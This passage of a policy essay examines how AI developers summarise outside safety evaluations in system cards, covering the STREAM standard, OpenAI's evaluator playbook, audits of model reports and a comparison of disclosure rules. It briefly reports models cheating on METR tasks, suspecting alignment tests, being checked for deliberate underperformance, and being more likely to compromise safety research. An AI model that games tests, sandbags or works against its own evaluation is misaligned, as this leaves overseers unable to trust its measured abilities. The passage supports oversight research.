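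Under the criterion closest to implied endorsement, a developer must state whether any notable uncertainties or disagreements arose while it was running and interpreting the tests to meet the minimum. If there were none, it must say so explicitly. For full credit, it must summarise the disagreements and explain how it dealt with them.

The duty to say "none" is valuable because readers don't have to interpret silence. A developer that doesn't mention disagreement in its card makes no claim about whether there was any. If OpenAI had written in the GPT-4.5 card that "no evaluator disagreed with our risk rating", it would have had to ask METR and Apollo first, and either could have disputed the statement.

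But the criterion may not cover outside evaluators. McCaslin and colleagues justify it by the need for openness about "internal agreement", and their example begins with three members of a developer's eight-person safety team who disagree about the risk. The example also reports a 2–1 vote by three outside experts, so McCaslin and colleagues plainly thought outside dissent could be included. A developer could still satisfy the wording by reporting only on its own staff, and the developer also decides which disagreements are notable.

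Other criteria would prevent particular misunderstandings. A developer must say which version of the model was tested and whether it was the one released. Readers needed this information to understand Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4. The developer must also say what results would have changed its conclusion. METR made a similar request of OpenAI about the criteria for High. A link to another document earns no credit, because readers should find the essential evidence in one place. McCaslin and colleagues also advise developers to let outside evaluators fill in the details they know best, such as how they built the test.

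If some information is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the card. The public can then read that body's own words. The statement should address a specific question, because readers could easily mistake a statement only that the testing was rigorous for approval of the model.

One of STREAM's model answers shows how hard the problem is to avoid. In it, an imaginary developer writes that six government biosecurity experts "confirmed" that its tests covered the most important abilities and "independently confirmed our risk categorization". This endorsement is explicit, and it would be fair if the experts had said so. But STREAM doesn't require the developer to quote them, record their approval of the sentence or report what they were shown. A real developer could therefore follow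 this example and earn credit for transparency while overstating what its experts believed.

### OpenAI's playbook for evaluators

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on May 29, 2026, OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators report which claim the test was meant to support, what the tasks involved, and exactly which system they tested. They should also report the time and computing budget, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how they checked for problems that could distort the score, such as cheating, refusals, faulty questions, answers the model had already seen, and deliberate underperformance.

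This is sensible advice, and OpenAI illustrates it with fair summaries of outside work. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours once METR discounted successes the model achieved by cheating. Apollo found little sign that GPT-5.5 underperformed on purpose. But it found signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples where a high score might have had bad consequences for the model, and in none of the comparison samples. OpenAI reports both parts of each finding and argues that readers are better off with both.

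The playbook has no equivalent rule for the developer. An evaluator who follows it will explain which claim the test supports, but the developer may then leave that explanation out of the system card. OpenAI wrote in the playbook that an estimate is more useful when readers can see how much it depends on how cheating is treated. Four weeks later, its GPT-5.6 system card left out the three METR estimates that would have shown this, although it linked to the report that contains them.

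OpenAI could close much of the gap by following its own first recommendation. If developers had to repeat the evaluator's own statement of what a test could support, readers of the GPT-5.6 card would have been less likely to attribute OpenAI's conclusion about High to METR. The playbook's glossary already distinguishes an "evaluation", which is a particular test, from an "assessment", which is a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. Using these terms consistently would make it harder for a developer to present an evaluation as an assessment.

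OpenAI hopes that the playbook will influence national and international standards. If it does, those standards may include detailed rules for evaluators but none for the companies that summarise the evaluations.

### What audits of system cards have found

Two outside groups have examined how developers report their tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti use the STREAM standard to score and compare OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

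At least one of the three reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that the researchers counted. No single report did nearly as well:

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met, for a single test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA; 8 of 22 for long-form questions on biological risk |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 |

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The missing items included example questions, full details of how the developer drew out the model's abilities, and the results that would have changed its conclusion.

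The study also includes an example of how an outside organisation's name can lend weight to a result it didn't produce. SecureBio created a virology troubleshooting test, and OpenAI ran a version of it in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

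OpenAI can't be blamed for ignoring a recommendation that SecureBio hadn't yet published, and it disclosed the format it used. But a reader who saw an expert group's test in the o3 report could reasonably have assumed that the group considered the result a sound measure of the model. SecureBio's preferred method led to a different conclusion about whether the danger was growing.

These scores measure how fully the companies described their chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed and colleagues did not score how fairly the companies summarised outside evaluators, and they excluded red teaming, which makes up much of the outside work. They also scored only three reports from one season, chosen because they were among the most detailed. Before settling the scores, the researchers sent each company's safety team a draft of its assessment, invited objections and considered them. The companies'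 own outside evaluators often don't get this chance to see a draft and object to it.

Simula's analysis of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 deals more directly with outside findings. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They highlighted the UK AI Safety Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test it.

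Anthropic included this finding in the card. The researchers object that it reported this and other ways the model had become less safe "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and credit Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some other respects.

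Someone who reads only the heading will think the government testers were reassured too. A disclosure law does little about this, because Anthropic disclosed both the tester and the result. To use California's ban, the attorney general would have to argue that the heading made the card misleading even though the contrary figure appeared below it. Simula's published summary gives no scores and doesn't quote the heading, so this remains one team's judgement about emphasis. An evaluator with the right to approve the passage, including its heading, could have raised the point before publication.

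### The instruments compared

In the table, a dash marks an open question and does not mean "no".

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer disclose outside evaluators? | Must it supply or publish their own report? | Must its summary be accurate? | May the evaluator object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; underlying duties apply since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, to the AI Office | Available reports go to the AI Office, not necessarily to the public | No specific rule on summaries; fines for misleading answers to formal requests | No right to review the summary; a limit on blocking publication, in a measure on testing after release |
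| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, publicly, for large developers | No | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exception | No right to review or sue |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | — | — | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315 | — | — | — | — | — |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Voluntary; describes practice | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
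| STREAM | Voluntary; chemical and biological benchmarks only | For full credit, if their work was important evidence | No, but an outside statement can stand in for withheld details | No check by the evaluator | No, but the developer must report notable disagreements |
| OpenAI's playbook | Voluntary; addressed to evaluators | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
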